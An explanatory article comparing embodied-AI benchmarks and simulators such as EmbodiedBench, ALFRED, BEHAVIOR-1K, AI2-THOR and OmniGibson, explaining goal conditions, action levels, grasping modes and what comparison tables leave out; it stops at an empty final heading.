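# Comparing embodied-AI benchmarks by domain, action level and simulator, and what they leave untested

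## What is an embodied-AI benchmark, and what do comparison tables record about it?

Embodied AI is the study of agents that perceive a physical or simulated world through sensors and act in it through a body. The body may be a real robot, or little more than a camera that moves around a simulated kitchen. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with passive tasks such as image classification, where a model labels independent samples and its answer doesn't affect what it sees next. An embodied agent's actions do affect what it sees next, and some of their effects are permanent. For example, an agent that slices the only apple in the house can no longer put a whole apple in the fridge.

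An embodied-AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks in one or more simulators, together with an interface, limits and a scoring rule. Papers that introduce a new benchmark usually include a table comparing it with earlier ones, with columns such as "action level" and "fine-grained". Those columns are hard to understand without knowing what happens in a single test run.

### One episode, from instruction to score

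*EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes the record of one such run, or episode. The agent is instructed to slice a tomato, heat it in the microwave and put it in the sink. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general language model that Anthropic released in 2024, makes the agent's decisions. The kitchen exists in AI2-THOR, a simulator, which is software that holds the scene, applies actions and renders what the agent sees.

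At the start, the model receives one picture from the agent's viewpoint and a text prompt. The prompt contains the instruction, the rules for each kind of action, some worked examples from other tasks, and a numbered list of every command available in that scene. The list has 171 to 298 entries, such as "find a Knife" or "open the Microwave". This set of permitted commands is the action interface. It has no command for taking a step or moving a hand. "Find a Knife" brings the agent to a knife wherever the knife is.

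The model replies with a description of the picture, some reasoning and a plan. The simulator rejected the first action in Claude's first plan as invalid, so Claude had to plan again. Its second plan had twenty actions, the most the prompt allows. The agent found a knife, picked it up, found a tomato and sliced it. It can hold only one object at a time, so it put the knife down in the sink before going back for the tomato. It then opened the microwave, put the tomato in, closed the door, switched the microwave on and off, opened the door, took the tomato out and closed the door again. The last two actions took the tomato to the sink. Including the invalid one, Claude took 21 actions, within the limit of 30 steps.

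After each action, the simulator also returns text feedback on whether the action worked and, if it didn't, a likely reason, such as the agent's hand already being full. An episode ends when the task succeeds, the budget runs out, the model produces more than ten invalid actions, or the model outputs an empty plan because it wrongly treats the task as finished.

No person judges the result. The simulator checks a goal condition, a logical statement about objects and their states, written here in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems. The scheme comes from an older benchmark that supplied the household tasks. Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ALFRED*, explain it with an instruction to put a hot potato slice on the counter, which breaks down into four conditions:

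- a potato is sliced;
- a potato slice is hot;
- a potato slice is on a counter;
- the hot slice and the slice on the counter are the same slice.

The last condition is needed because slicing produces several slices, and an agent could heat one and leave a different, cold one on the counter. An agent that slices the potato and puts a cold slice on the counter meets two of the four conditions, so it scores 50% on what Shridhar and colleagues call goal-condition success and zero on task success. The tomato task's conditions have the same structure, with the sink in place of the counter. None of these conditions involves the knife, so leaving the knife in the sink as well does not lower the agent's score.

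The main result is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent meets the goal condition within the limits. EmbodiedBench has 300 household tasks of this kind, in six groups of 50, so one additional success or failure changes the overall rate by a third of a percentage point and its group's rate by two points.

### What belongs to the simulator and what to the benchmark

Like EmbodiedBench, the original ALFRED uses the AI2-THOR simulator and checks the same sort of goal condition. The kitchens and chores are also largely the same, but ALFRED tests the agent differently. Its agent has thirteen actions: five move it or turn its view, seven handle objects, and one ends the episode. To pick up a tomato, the agent must also mark the tomato's pixels in the image. The expert demonstrations average 50 actions, and the limits are 1,000 steps and ten failed actions.

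*BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark and a simulator as distinct parts. The benchmark defines 1,000 everyday activities by their initial and goal conditions, written in predicate logic. The simulator, OmniGibson, supplies the physics and rendering, and can generate endless starting layouts that fit an activity's initial conditions.

Other benchmarks need no logic. In PointNav, a navigation challenge that Deitke and colleagues describe, the agent must reach a given coordinate in an unfamiliar building. It succeeds if it issues a "done" command within 0.2 metres of the goal and within 500 steps.

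### The formal model

Yang and colleagues model the episode as a partially observable Markov decision process with a language instruction. In a Markov decision process, the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the action taken. "Partially observable" means the agent never sees the whole state. The model has seven parts, $(S, A, \Omega, T, \mathcal{O}, L, \mathcal{R})$.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the tomato episode |
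|---|---|---|
| $S$ | Possible states of the world | Where every object is, which doors are open, which slices are hot |
| $A$ | Actions open to the agent | The numbered list of commands |
| $\Omega$ | Possible observations | Every picture the agent's camera could deliver |
| $T$ | How an action changes the state | Switching on the microwave heats the slice inside |
| $\mathcal{O}$ | How states relate to observations | A slice behind the microwave door is in the state but in no picture |
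| $L$ | The language instruction | Slice, heat, put in the sink |
| $\mathcal{R}$ | The reward | 1 once a hot slice is in the sink, otherwise 0 |

At time $t$ the agent has a history $h_t = (a_0, I_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, I_t)$ of its past actions $a$ and the images $I$ that followed them. A policy $\pi(a_t \mid L, h_t)$ picks the next action from the instruction $L$ and that history. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected final reward, $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[r_\tau]$, where $\tau$ is the step at which the episode stops. Because the reward is either 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability of success, and the success rate over a benchmark's tasks estimates that probability.

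In practice, agents use less information than the formula allows. Yang and colleagues found that the models of the time performed poorly when given several past images, so they mostly supplied only the current image, with the earlier actions and feedback as text. Because a model may also plan many actions in one call, Claude chose actions 2 to 21 from a single image. Its description of that image mentions cabinets, a stove, two pots and a microwave, but not a knife or a tomato.

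The definition of the reward, which is 1 when the state satisfies $L$, also has a gap, because a simulator cannot test a state against an English sentence. *UniETP* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that joins four simulators under one interface, therefore separates the instruction from the goal formula. It defines a task by an instruction, an initial state, a goal formula and an environment, and includes the step limit $H$ in the model. (In its notation, $I$ is the instruction and $L$ is the goal formula.) The separation matters when the instruction and the formula disagree. Yang and colleagues found ALFRED instructions containing "potato" where the underlying task concerned a tomato, so an agent that followed them exactly would fail.

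UniETP's agents must also issue a stop action when they judge the task complete. EmbodiedBench ends an episode as soon as the goal condition holds, so an agent can succeed without detecting that it has finished.

### Language-model agents and trained policies

The formal model doesn't specify where the policy comes from, and the benchmarks in the tables were designed for policies from different sources. Shridhar and colleagues built ALFRED to train policies, which here means fitting a model to demonstrations. ALFRED has 8,055 expert demonstrations and 25,743 English descriptions of them, which together give 428,322 pairs of an image and the action the expert took next. The baseline, a neural network trained on those pairs to imitate the expert step by step, completed under 5% of the tasks. The main kind of trained policy today is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps images and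 an instruction to motor commands.

A language-model agent has had no such training. It uses a general model with fixed weights and learns about the task only from the prompt, which is known as in-context learning. Yang and colleagues adapted ALFRED to test this by putting up to ten of its training demonstrations into the prompt as worked examples. They took the test tasks from ALFRED's "seen" validation set, whose rooms also occur in the training data. The difference in performance between seen and unseen rooms measures how well a trained policy generalises, but it is much less informative for a model that never trained on ALFRED's demonstrations.

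Until 2026 the two sorts of agent mostly did different jobs: language models planned in commands like "find a Knife", and trained policies moved arms and grippers. General models have since begun to do the second job too. In September 2026, the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* reported tests in which OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra produced numerical robot actions directly. The team also tested Astra in combination with a VLA called π0.5, so some agents now belong to both categories. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports a similar evaluation on five established manipulation benchmarks, without a specialised action policy or task-specific changes to the model's weights.

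Trained policies and general models are hard to compare, because a trained policy has normally studied the benchmark's demonstrations and a general model has not. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), which covers twelve benchmarks, tried to reduce this difference by giving Astra the same demonstrations where they existed. Astra studied them and wrote itself notes and reusable code, which were frozen before testing. Every test episode started in a fresh session so that nothing could pass from one episode to the next. Success rates from this procedure and from a bare prompt are both results for a "language-model agent", even though the two agents had very different information.

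### The comparison table

EmbodiedBench's table has twelve rows, including several for benchmarks not yet mentioned here. ALFWorld is a text-based version of ALFRED. LoTa-Bench tests language models as household planners, and Embodied Agent Interface splits such planning into four stages and scores each. Language Rearrangement has a robot tidy objects in the Habitat simulator. VLMbench and VLABench test how well robot arms follow instructions, and GOAT-bench tests navigation. AgentBench and VisualAgentBench test general models on tasks that include household chores, games and using the web.

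| Benchmark | Category | Action level | Environments | Test tasks | Multimodal | Fine-grained | LLM/VLM support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household | High | 1 | 274 | no | no | no |
| ALFRED | Household | High | 1 | 3,062 | yes | no | no |
| VLMbench | Manipulation | Low | 1 | 4,760 | yes | no | no |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | Household | High | 1 | 1,000 | yes | no | no |
| Language Rearrangement | Household | High | 1 | 1,000 | yes | yes | no |
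| GOAT-bench | Navigation | Low | 1 | 3,919 | yes | no | no |
| AgentBench | Multi-domain | High | 8 | 1,091 | no | no | yes |
| LoTa-Bench | Household | High | 2 | 308 | no | no | yes |
| VisualAgentBench | Multi-domain | High | 5 | 746 | yes | no | yes |
| Embodied Agent Interface | Household | High | 2 | 438 | no | yes | yes |
| VLABench | Manipulation | Low | 1 | 100 | yes | yes | yes |
| EmbodiedBench | Multi-domain | High and low | 4 | 1,128 | yes | yes | yes |

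Some of these entries are open to dispute, but the meaning of the columns is mostly clear.

"Category" is the domain of the tasks. "Multi-domain" means household chores, navigation and manipulation for EmbodiedBench, but for AgentBench and VisualAgentBench it includes games and websites, where the agent has no body in a room.

"Action level" describes the commands in the action interface. Yang and colleagues call an action low-level if it directly specifies a displacement, such as moving forward 0.1 metres. For a robot arm, a low-level action is a list of seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the change in orientation, and one for whether the gripper is open or closed. A high-level action is a command that breaks down into a sequence of low-level actions, $a^h = [a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n]$. For example, "Find a Knife" is high-level because it stands for a series of turns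 and steps.

"Environments" counts separate task settings, not simulators. EmbodiedBench's four environments run on three simulators because the household and navigation tasks both use AI2-THOR.

The "Test tasks" column needs the most care because its unit changes from row to row. ALFRED's 3,062 is the number of English descriptions in its two test sets (1,533 and 1,529), and several people described each demonstration. BEHAVIOR-1K's 1,000 is the number of activity definitions, and each activity can start from any number of layouts. EmbodiedBench's 1,128 is the number of individual test instances.

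"Multimodal" records whether the agent receives images as well as text. "Fine-grained" means the benchmark reports several dimensions of performance instead of one overall accuracy. EmbodiedBench does this by sorting its tasks into six groups, including tasks that refer to an object by its appearance and tasks that need a long series of actions.

Yang and colleagues do not define "LLM/VLM support" (large language models and vision-language models), but most of the "yes" entries are for suites designed to evaluate such models. A "no" does not rule out testing a language model, since three of EmbodiedBench's four environments are adapted from ALFRED, Language Rearrangement and VLMbench, which all have a "no" in that column.

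The bottom row is the only one with a "yes" in all three of the last columns and both action levels. This is normal, because the people who make these tables have just built a benchmark and choose columns in which it differs from the others. The table is therefore as much a case for the new benchmark as a survey of the old ones, and the choice of columns is good evidence of what its makers thought was missing at the time.

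### How the columns changed

In 2019, benchmarks lacked a link between language, vision and action. Shridhar and colleagues compared ALFRED with other datasets in a table whose columns fell under three headings. The language columns gave the number of human annotations and their granularity. The virtual environment columns recorded visual quality and whether objects could move or change state. The inference columns recorded what the agent sees and how it moves and handles things. The rows were datasets of annotated cooking videos, route-following tasks and question-answering tasks, most of which had nothing for an agent to pick up. The table uses the label "High&Low" for language, because ALFRED has both overall goals and step-by-step instructions, whereas EmbodiedBench's table, six years later, uses the same words for actions.

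Li and colleagues instead complained that researchers invented the tasks and that simulators were realistic only where those tasks required it. They asked 1,461 people what they would want a robot to do. Their table lists the benchmarks across the top and two groups of criteria down the side. "Diversity" includes whether the activities come from a survey of human preferences, and the numbers of scene types, object categories and object models. "Realism" includes fluids, cloth, heat and a visual quality score from human raters. Another row records whether a benchmark concentrates on task planning, control or both. It is similar to the later "action level" column, but it describes what researchers want to study, whereas action level describes the interface. No criterion covers language models.

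By 2026 support for language models no longer set a new benchmark apart. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026) kept the columns for fine-grained scoring and images and added two more, "Native" and "Decoupled". "Native" means that the agent must use the simulator's basic movements and choose the distances and angles itself. They object that commands such as "teleport to the desk" hide whether a model can navigate or line itself up with an object. EmbodiedBench has low-level navigation but still gets a cross under "Native", because each of its moves has a fixed size, such as 0.25 metres. "Decoupled" means that the benchmark has tasks that each test a single skill, such as turning the camera until a visible object is centred in view.

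Xu and colleagues, by contrast, limited themselves to planning. Their table lists which of four simulators each benchmark uses. It counts types of task, while EmbodiedBench's table counts test tasks, so ALFRED's figure is 7 instead of 3,062. Further columns cover object states, complicated instructions and automatic task generation. "Instance" records whether the goal can require one particular cup, such as the dirty one; older benchmarks often accept any cup. "Logic" covers goals that a plain list of final conditions cannot express, such as doing one thing before another or treating every object of a kind alike.

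The column for multiple action levels has a cross for all ten earlier benchmarks and a tick for UniETP, which offers three modes. The easiest mode gives the agent a list of every object in the scene and a single command for heating food in a microwave. That command would have replaced much of the second half of Claude's plan. In the hardest mode, the agent knows only which rooms exist, and to pick up the tomato it would have to find it and draw a box around it in the image. The step limit rises from 50 to 150 to allow for the searching.

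## What can each simulator represent?

A goal condition can only refer to what the simulator tracks. "A potato slice is hot" works as a condition in AI2-THOR because AI2-THOR stores a temperature for every object. In a simulator that stores only shapes and positions, a goal can require the potato to be on the counter but not to be hot. The simulator also determines how much of the work the agent has to do. Some simulators put a mug in the agent's hand on request, while others require the agent to grip it with fingers.

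### Which benchmark runs on which simulator

Most household benchmarks for language-model agents use one of a few simulators. ALFRED, two parts of EmbodiedBench and half of LoTa-Bench run on AI2-THOR. The other half of LoTa-Bench runs on VirtualHome, which animates a human figure carrying out short programs of household actions. GOAT-bench, Language Rearrangement and PARTNR run on Habitat. In PARTNR, a robot and a simulated person share the chores.

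Xu and colleagues' comparison table marks the remaining household benchmarks "B" for BEHAVIOR, but that label covers two simulators. BEHAVIOR-100 runs on iGibson 2.0, and BEHAVIOR-1K runs on its successor, OmniGibson. Embodied Agent Interface uses the 100 activities from BEHAVIOR-100, while VisualAgentBench's household tasks use OmniGibson. Of the two simulators, only OmniGibson has liquids that pour and cloth that folds.

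Manipulation benchmarks mostly use general robotics software. RLBench, a set of 100 tasks for a robot arm, runs on CoppeliaSim, as does VLMbench, which builds on RLBench. VLABench, LIBERO (tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa (kitchen tasks) use MuJoCo, a physics engine designed for simulating contact. ManiSkill runs on SAPIEN, which specialises in objects with moving parts, such as cabinets. OmniGibson uses the same physics and rendering software as Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robotics simulator.

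| Simulator | How an object is picked up | State changes | Liquids and cloth | Sensors available | Scenes and objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2-THOR | By command | Open, on, sliced, cooked, broken, dirty, filled; hot, cold or room temperature | Liquid is a label; no cloth | Colour, depth, object outlines, full object data | 120 single rooms at first, generated houses later; 125 object categories |
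| VirtualHome | By command | Open, on, clean, plugged in | Neither | Colour, depth, object outlines, full object data | Furnished flats; 181 categories |
| Habitat 2.0 and 3.0 | Object sticks to the gripper | Doors and drawers open | Neither | Colour, depth, object outlines, joint positions | Variants of one flat (2.0), whole houses (3.0); 389 categories |
| iGibson 2.0 | Contact forces, or with help | Open, on, sliced; temperature, wetness and dirt as numbers | Water droplets; no cloth | Colour, depth, laser scan, joint positions | 15 houses; over 300 categories |
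| OmniGibson | Contact forces, or with help | As iGibson 2.0, plus on fire, filled, folded and others | Both | Colour, depth, object outlines, laser scan, joint positions | 50 scenes, including shops and offices; over 1,800 categories |
| CoppeliaSim (RLBench, VLMbench) | Object is fixed to the closed gripper | Positions of doors, drawers and switches | Small balls stand in for liquid; no cloth | Colour and depth from several cameras, joint positions | One arm at a table |
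| MuJoCo | Contact forces | Joint angles; the benchmark adds the rest | Cloth possible; no pourable liquid | Cameras, joint positions, contact forces | From a tabletop to a full kitchen |
| SAPIEN (ManiSkill) | Contact forces | Joint angles | Soft materials in some later tasks | Cameras, joint positions | Mostly one or a few objects |
| Isaac Sim | Contact forces | Joint angles; the benchmark adds the rest | Both | Cameras, laser scan, joint positions, contact forces | Whatever the benchmark loads |

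The sensors column lists what each simulator can provide, but a benchmark may give its agent much less. The Allen Institute for AI's *Environment State*, part of AI2-THOR's documentation, lists a colour image, a depth map, the outline of each object and metadata among the data available after an action. The metadata describes every interactive object in the room, including an egg in a closed fridge, which an agent that receives only the image can't detect without opening the door.

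Scene counts are also hard to compare, because a scene can be one room or several. *AI2-THOR* (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017) describes 120 scenes that artists modelled from photographs, each a single kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom. The 170 layouts that Xu and colleagues draw from four simulators average seven rooms and 210 objects, so finding a cup is a much larger part of the task.

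### Picking things up

The original AI2-THOR agent is an upright capsule, 1.8 metres tall, with no arms. When it issues the pick-up command, the object teleports to a fixed position in front of the camera, according to the Allen Institute for AI's *Interactive Physics*. The command fails if something blocks that position or if the object is out of range (by default, more than 1.5 metres away). Anything resting on the object moves with it, however badly balanced, so an agent that picks up a plate also picks up the egg on it. When the agent puts an object down, the benchmark's designers can either let the physics engine settle it, in which case it may roll off and the result can vary between runs, or have the simulator fix it in place.

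OmniGibson has three grasping modes. In Stanford's code, "physical" grasping relies on friction and finger force alone. "Assisted" grasping magnetises an object that is touching the fingers and lies between them, and "sticky" grasping magnetises anything the fingers touch. The older BEHAVIOR-100 also has three modes because grasping is so difficult that it would otherwise hold up research on planning and perception, according to its documentation, Stanford's *Embodiments*.

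Li and colleagues measured how much simplified grasping and movement help agents. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to choose among ready-made commands such as "navigate", "pick" and "place". During training, the pick command fixed an object rigidly to the gripper once all the fingers touched it, and the robot jumped straight to the end position of each movement. They then tested the agents without these simplifications.

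| Grasping | Movement | Storing decorations | Collecting trash | Cleaning a table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attached on contact | Jumps to end position | 48% | 42% | 77% |
| Attached on contact | Full path | 46% | 36% | 73% |
| Contact forces only | Full path | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Simulating the full path made little difference, but physical grasping reduced every success rate to zero. This doesn't mean the agents chose the wrong actions, because the pick command is a hand-written routine that lowers the gripper onto the object and closes it. Li and colleagues describe a routine that can physically grasp arbitrary objects as an open research problem. The experiment therefore shows how much household success rates can depend on assisted grasping, but not how well a policy trained to grasp would do.

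A low-level interface doesn't guarantee that a simulator models the physics of grasping. RLBench's agents control the gripper's position, but when the gripper closes on an object that its sensor detects, the software attaches the object to the gripper. The agent has to reach the right place at the right angle, but doesn't have to squeeze hard enough to stop a bottle slipping.

### Labels and physical quantities

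Simulators differ similarly in how they handle cooking. In AI2-THOR, "cooked" is a true-or-false label that a command can set directly. The Allen Institute for AI's documentation for version 2.1.0 also describes automatic rules. For example, a potato in a microwave that is switched on becomes cooked, and anything in the microwave becomes "Hot". An object's temperature can be Hot, Cold or Room Temperature, and a heated object returns to room temperature some time after it leaves the heat.

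iGibson 2.0 stores temperature as a number that changes when an object is near or inside an active source of heat or cold. *iGibson 2.0* (2021) defines a cooked object by the highest temperature it has reached during the episode, $T^{max}$:

$$T_{cooked} \le T^{max} < T_{burnt}$$

Food therefore stays cooked after it cools, and an agent that leaves it on the heat too long burns it, which makes the "cooked" condition false. OmniGibson uses the same rule with thresholds for each kind of food, such as 74°C for a chicken leg and 58°C for squash. The rule is a simplification, because an object has one temperature throughout and counts as cooked the moment it reaches the threshold.

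Slicing in OmniGibson is also partly physical. A knife has to press on the object with a force above a threshold, 10 newtons by default. The simulator then replaces the whole object with two ready-made halves.

### Heating and serving soup

The table shows how three simulators would handle each step of a hypothetical benchmark task in which an agent heats soup in a pot, pours it into a bowl and serves it. "Label" means the simulator changes a stored value by rule, without simulating the process.

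| Step | AI2-THOR | Habitat 2.0 | OmniGibson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the pot | Command | Pot sticks to gripper | Physics, or magnetised |
| Have soup in the pot | Label, and only as water | Cannot be expressed | Particles; a rule turns ingredients into soup |
| Put the pot on the burner | Physics, or fixed in place | Physics | Physics |
| Switch on the burner | Label | Cannot be expressed | Label, changed by pressing a virtual button |
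| Heat the soup | Label on the pot | Cannot be expressed | A temperature that rises by rule |
| Pour it into the bowl | Cannot be expressed | Cannot be expressed | Physics |
| Put the bowl on the table | Command | Physics | Physics |

The Allen Institute for AI's *Object State Changes* lists coffee, wine and water as the only liquids in AI2-THOR, so water would have to stand in for soup. The pot fills when the agent holds it under a running tap, and it becomes Hot when it stands over a lit burner. But the water is only a property of the pot, so it has no temperature of its own and cannot be poured. If the agent tilts the pot far enough, the water disappears without making a puddle or reaching the bowl. A benchmark could let the agent fill the bowl with a separate command, but then the agent would not be pouring.

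Habitat 2.0 models rigid objects and objects with hinges or runners, such as doors and drawers. It can test the part of the task that involves moving objects, such as bringing the pot to the stove and the bowl to the table.

In OmniGibson, the soup consists of particles that flow, so an agent with poor aim spills it. By default, a bowl counts as filled when particles take up half its volume. Several other steps follow fixed rules instead of simulated physics. In the gazpacho rule that Li and colleagues give, tomato juice, cucumber, basil and other ingredients go into a saucepan, and the simulator replaces them with gazpacho. Heating depends on distance from an active heat source, and the simulator doesn't model flame or convection.

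The goal language of BEHAVIOR-1K, OmniGibson's benchmark, treats all the soup in a scene as a single thing, because particles from two pots could mix and no longer belong to either. An activity therefore can't require hot soup in the bowl and cold soup in the fridge. BEHAVIOR-1K also leaves out activities that involve other people, such as handing someone the bowl.

### BEHAVIOR-1K's evidence about its rivals

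Li and colleagues counted how many of their 1,000 activities each set of simulator features can support. Habitat 2.0 could support 23% of them, and a simulator without fluids, cloth and other deformable objects could support less than half.

The comparison favours OmniGibson by design. Before asking the public which activities they wanted robots to do, Li and colleagues removed those that OmniGibson or their goal language couldn't handle. They cut making soap and steaming clothes because of the chemistry and physics involved, sweetening food because it requires taste, and drying seeds overnight because it takes too long. OmniGibson therefore supports all the remaining activities, and the 23% is a share of what OmniGibson can do, not of housework in general. An activity also counts as supported even when a rule replaces one of its processes, as with the gazpacho. The figure is still a useful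 measure of how much of this list a simulator without liquids, cloth and heat would miss.

The evidence on visual realism comes from a separate survey. Li and colleagues selected 50 images from each of five simulators and arranged them in groups of five, with one image from each simulator. Sixty online participants ranked the images in each group by realism. After inverting the ranks so that higher is better, Li and colleagues reported these averages:

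- OmniGibson: 3.20
- Habitat 2.0: 1.74
- AI2-THOR: 1.73
- iGibson 2.0: 1.69
- ThreeDWorld, another simulator of indoor scenes: 1.65

The reported scale of 1 to 5 can't be right. Ranks from 1 to 5 add up to 15 in every group, so the five averages should also add up to 15, but they add up to 10. A scale from 0 to 4 would fit. If that scale was used, OmniGibson's score is equivalent to 4.20 on the 1-to-5 scale, and the others' scores to about 2.7.

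The ranking method also means that a higher score for one simulator lowers the scores of others. Because OmniGibson has 3.20 of the 10 available points, the other four must average 1.70, however good they look. The scores show that participants usually preferred OmniGibson's images, by a clear margin, but they don't measure how realistic any of the simulators looks or how well it models physics. Li and colleagues were also evaluating their own simulator with images they had picked themselves, although they used only fully interactive scenes and avoided custom tuning of the graphics.

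Both comparisons use older versions of the rival simulators. A later revision of *AI2-THOR* (2017) includes arm-based manipulation and ProcTHOR-10K, a set of 10,000 automatically generated houses. *DualTHOR* (2025) puts two-armed humanoid robots among objects taken mainly from AI2-THOR, though it still represents a bottle only as filled or not filled. Habitat 3.0 added simulated people, which BEHAVIOR-1K lacked. These changes would affect a new comparison of scenes, bodies and activities, but they would help little with activities that need flowing liquids or cloth.

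### Physical detail, speed and the number of tasks

OmniGibson's extra physics takes time to compute. Li and colleagues timed the simulator on one consumer graphics card, with a motionless robot and small images, then switched features off one after another.

| Features running | House with 81 objects | House with 621 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 24 steps per second | 11 |
| Without fluids and cloth | 58 | 26 |
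| Also without updates to object states | 77 | 55 |
| Also without the robot | 90 | 60 |

Each step covers a sixtieth of a second of simulated time. With all features on, 30 seconds of pouring soup would take 75 seconds to simulate in the smaller house and nearly three minutes in the larger one. Without fluids, the smaller house runs at almost real time, but the soup can't be simulated.

Kolve and colleagues reported 70 actions per second for AI2-THOR on 2017 hardware, or 240 with eight copies running in parallel. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because one AI2-THOR action can open a microwave, which would take an OmniGibson robot hundreds of steps. The practical difference in speed is therefore larger than the difference between the figures. It matters most for policies that learn by trial and error over huge numbers of steps. A language-model agent that issues 30 commands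 in an episode can use a much slower simulator.

Physical detail also limits the number of tasks, because someone has to prepare the objects. In OmniGibson, an oven needs a marked heat source location, a pot needs a marked inner volume, and each food needs a cooking temperature. Li and colleagues used crowd workers and the language model GPT-3 for part of this work, and corrected the purchased 3D models by hand. In AI2-THOR, by contrast, a new kind of task can often reuse the existing labels.

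Li and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between diversity and realism. VirtualHome and ALFRED have many scenes, objects and state changes but little low-level physics. Habitat 2.0's household benchmark and ManiSkill simulate rigid bodies accurately but had only three and four activities respectively when Li and colleagues compared them. BEHAVIOR-1K has many activities and detailed physics, partly because it uses rules in place of the processes that are hardest to simulate. But its experiments covered only three of the 1,000 activities, and the agents succeeded in those only with assisted grasping.

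## What separates high-level from low-level actions, and how much does the choice change a score?

Papers call an action high-level when software does much of the work between the agent's decision and the robot's movement, as with the ready-made "pick" command in the BEHAVIOR-1K experiments. The software's share of the work affects what a success rate measures.

For Yang and colleagues, a low-level action specifies a displacement directly, and a high-level action breaks down into a sequence of low-level ones.

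They write the seven-number command for a robot arm as

$$a = [X, Y, Z, \text{Roll}, \text{Pitch}, \text{Yaw}, \text{Gripper}]$$

The first six numbers are changes in position and orientation, and the last opens or closes the gripper.

### An arm command in whole numbers

Yang and colleagues expected general models to perform poorly at this kind of control, so they made it coarser by dividing each position axis into 100 bins and each rotation axis into 120. The model outputs bin numbers instead of measurements. They give [57, 61, 20, 10, 60, 25, 1] as an example of a valid action.

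The rotations are easy to decode. If 120 bins cover a full turn, each bin is 3 degrees wide, so 10, 60 and 25 stand for 30, 180 and 75 degrees. The positions depend on the size of the workspace. With equal bins on an axis that runs from $x_{min}$ to $x_{max}$, bin $k$ corresponds to

$$x = x_{min} + \frac{k}{100}(x_{max} - x_{min})$$

In a workspace one metre long on each side, each bin would be one centimetre wide, and the gripper would go to a point 57, 61 and 20 centimetres along the three axes. The final 1 is one of the gripper's two states. Rounding to the nearest bin would introduce an error of up to half a centimetre on each axis and 1.5 degrees in each rotation, which hardly matters for picking up a block but matters a lot for inserting a plug.

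The definition describes X, Y and Z as displacements from the current position, but the example makes more sense as a destination. Its numbers have no sign, so they couldn't express a move to the left without some further convention. The agent also has only 15 steps per task, which is plausible if each step sets a destination but very few if each is a small movement. If the numbers are destinations, even this command leaves much of the work of moving the arm to a controller.

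Low-level tasks also vary widely in how many options they give the agent. The arm command has $100^3 \times 120^3 \times 2$ possible values, or about 3.5 trillion. EmbodiedBench's navigation tasks have eight actions: four directions of movement, two of rotation and two of camera tilt. The high-level household tasks fall in between, with 70 commands in Habitat and up to 298 in AI2-THOR.

### Putting an apple in the fridge at four levels

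Suppose an agent has to put an apple in the fridge. The apple is on a table two metres away, and the fridge is three metres beyond the table. The table below shows this task at four action levels, with commands modelled on those in existing benchmarks.

| Level | What the agent outputs | Number of commands | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite skill | "Store the apple in the fridge" | 1 | Everything, including the order of the steps |
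| Single skill | Find an apple, pick it up, find the fridge, open it, put the apple down, close the fridge | 6 | Finds the route, reaches and grasps |
| Base and camera movement | Turn right, tilt the camera down, move forward 0.25 metres, and so on | 20 forward moves, plus turns | Drives the wheels |
| Arm displacement | Lower the gripper 5 centimetres, rotate it, close it, raise it, and so on | Dozens | Works out joint angles and motor forces |

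A robot without ready-made skills needs the commands in both the third and fourth rows, because driving to the apple doesn't pick it up and a fixed arm can't reach the fridge. Many benchmarks avoid this by testing only one of the two. Others mix levels. The original ALFRED, for example, makes the agent take individual steps and turns but lets it pick up an object with one command.

Longer command sequences leave more room for error. If an agent gets each command right 98% of the time and can't correct mistakes, it completes a six-command plan 89% of the time and a sixty-command plan 30% of the time. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but it shows why a model with the same error rate per command can score much lower with low-level actions than with high-level ones.

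A high-level interface can also give away information. A command list that includes "find an apple" reveals that there is an apple, and the command takes the agent to it. EmbodiedBench's Habitat tasks also use high-level commands, but the agent can navigate only to furniture and other places where objects might be, so it may have to search several before it finds the apple.

### Why the two labels are ends of a scale

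Yang and colleagues define a high-level action as one that breaks down into smaller actions, which is true of almost every robot command. The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* defines an action as a command to the robot's control interface, such as a target pose, a change in joint angle or a navigation move. Standard control software can then carry out the command. For a target pose, inverse kinematics calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper there, and a feedback controller drives the motors until the joints reach those angles.

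How much a robot moves on one "low-level" command therefore depends on the controller's settings. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, one command sets a target relative to the arm's current pose, and the controller moves the arm toward it for up to ten control steps by default. Each step moves the gripper at most one centimetre, so one command moves it at most ten centimetres. In the BEHAVIOR runs of *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the robot can repeat one command for up to 100 simulation steps, which last more than three seconds.

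Programs are even harder to classify as high-level or low-level. *CaP-X* (2026), a framework for testing robot-control agents, has the agent write a Python program that calls tools for perception and motion planning. The environment runs the whole program before the agent's next turn, so a single turn might be one small movement or a loop that finds and picks up every apple in the room. The tools handle things like collisions and whether the arm can reach a point, but the agent decides how to combine them.

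Knowing which parts of the task the software handles is more informative than knowing whether a benchmark's actions are "high-level" or "low-level". The software may find the object, plan the route, choose the grasp, calculate the joint angles, or check that the action worked, and two benchmarks in the same category can differ on all of these.

Action level is a poor predictor of scores in EmbodiedBench. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model from 2024, completed 56.3% and 59.0% of the two sets of high-level household tasks. On the low-level tasks, it completed 57.7% in navigation and 28.9% in manipulation. The navigation score is about as high as the household scores, so low-level control isn't always harder. But the four sets also differ in tasks, robots and step limits, so the scores don't isolate the effect of action level. Measuring that effect requires giving the same model the same tasks through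 different interfaces.

### UniETP's three modes

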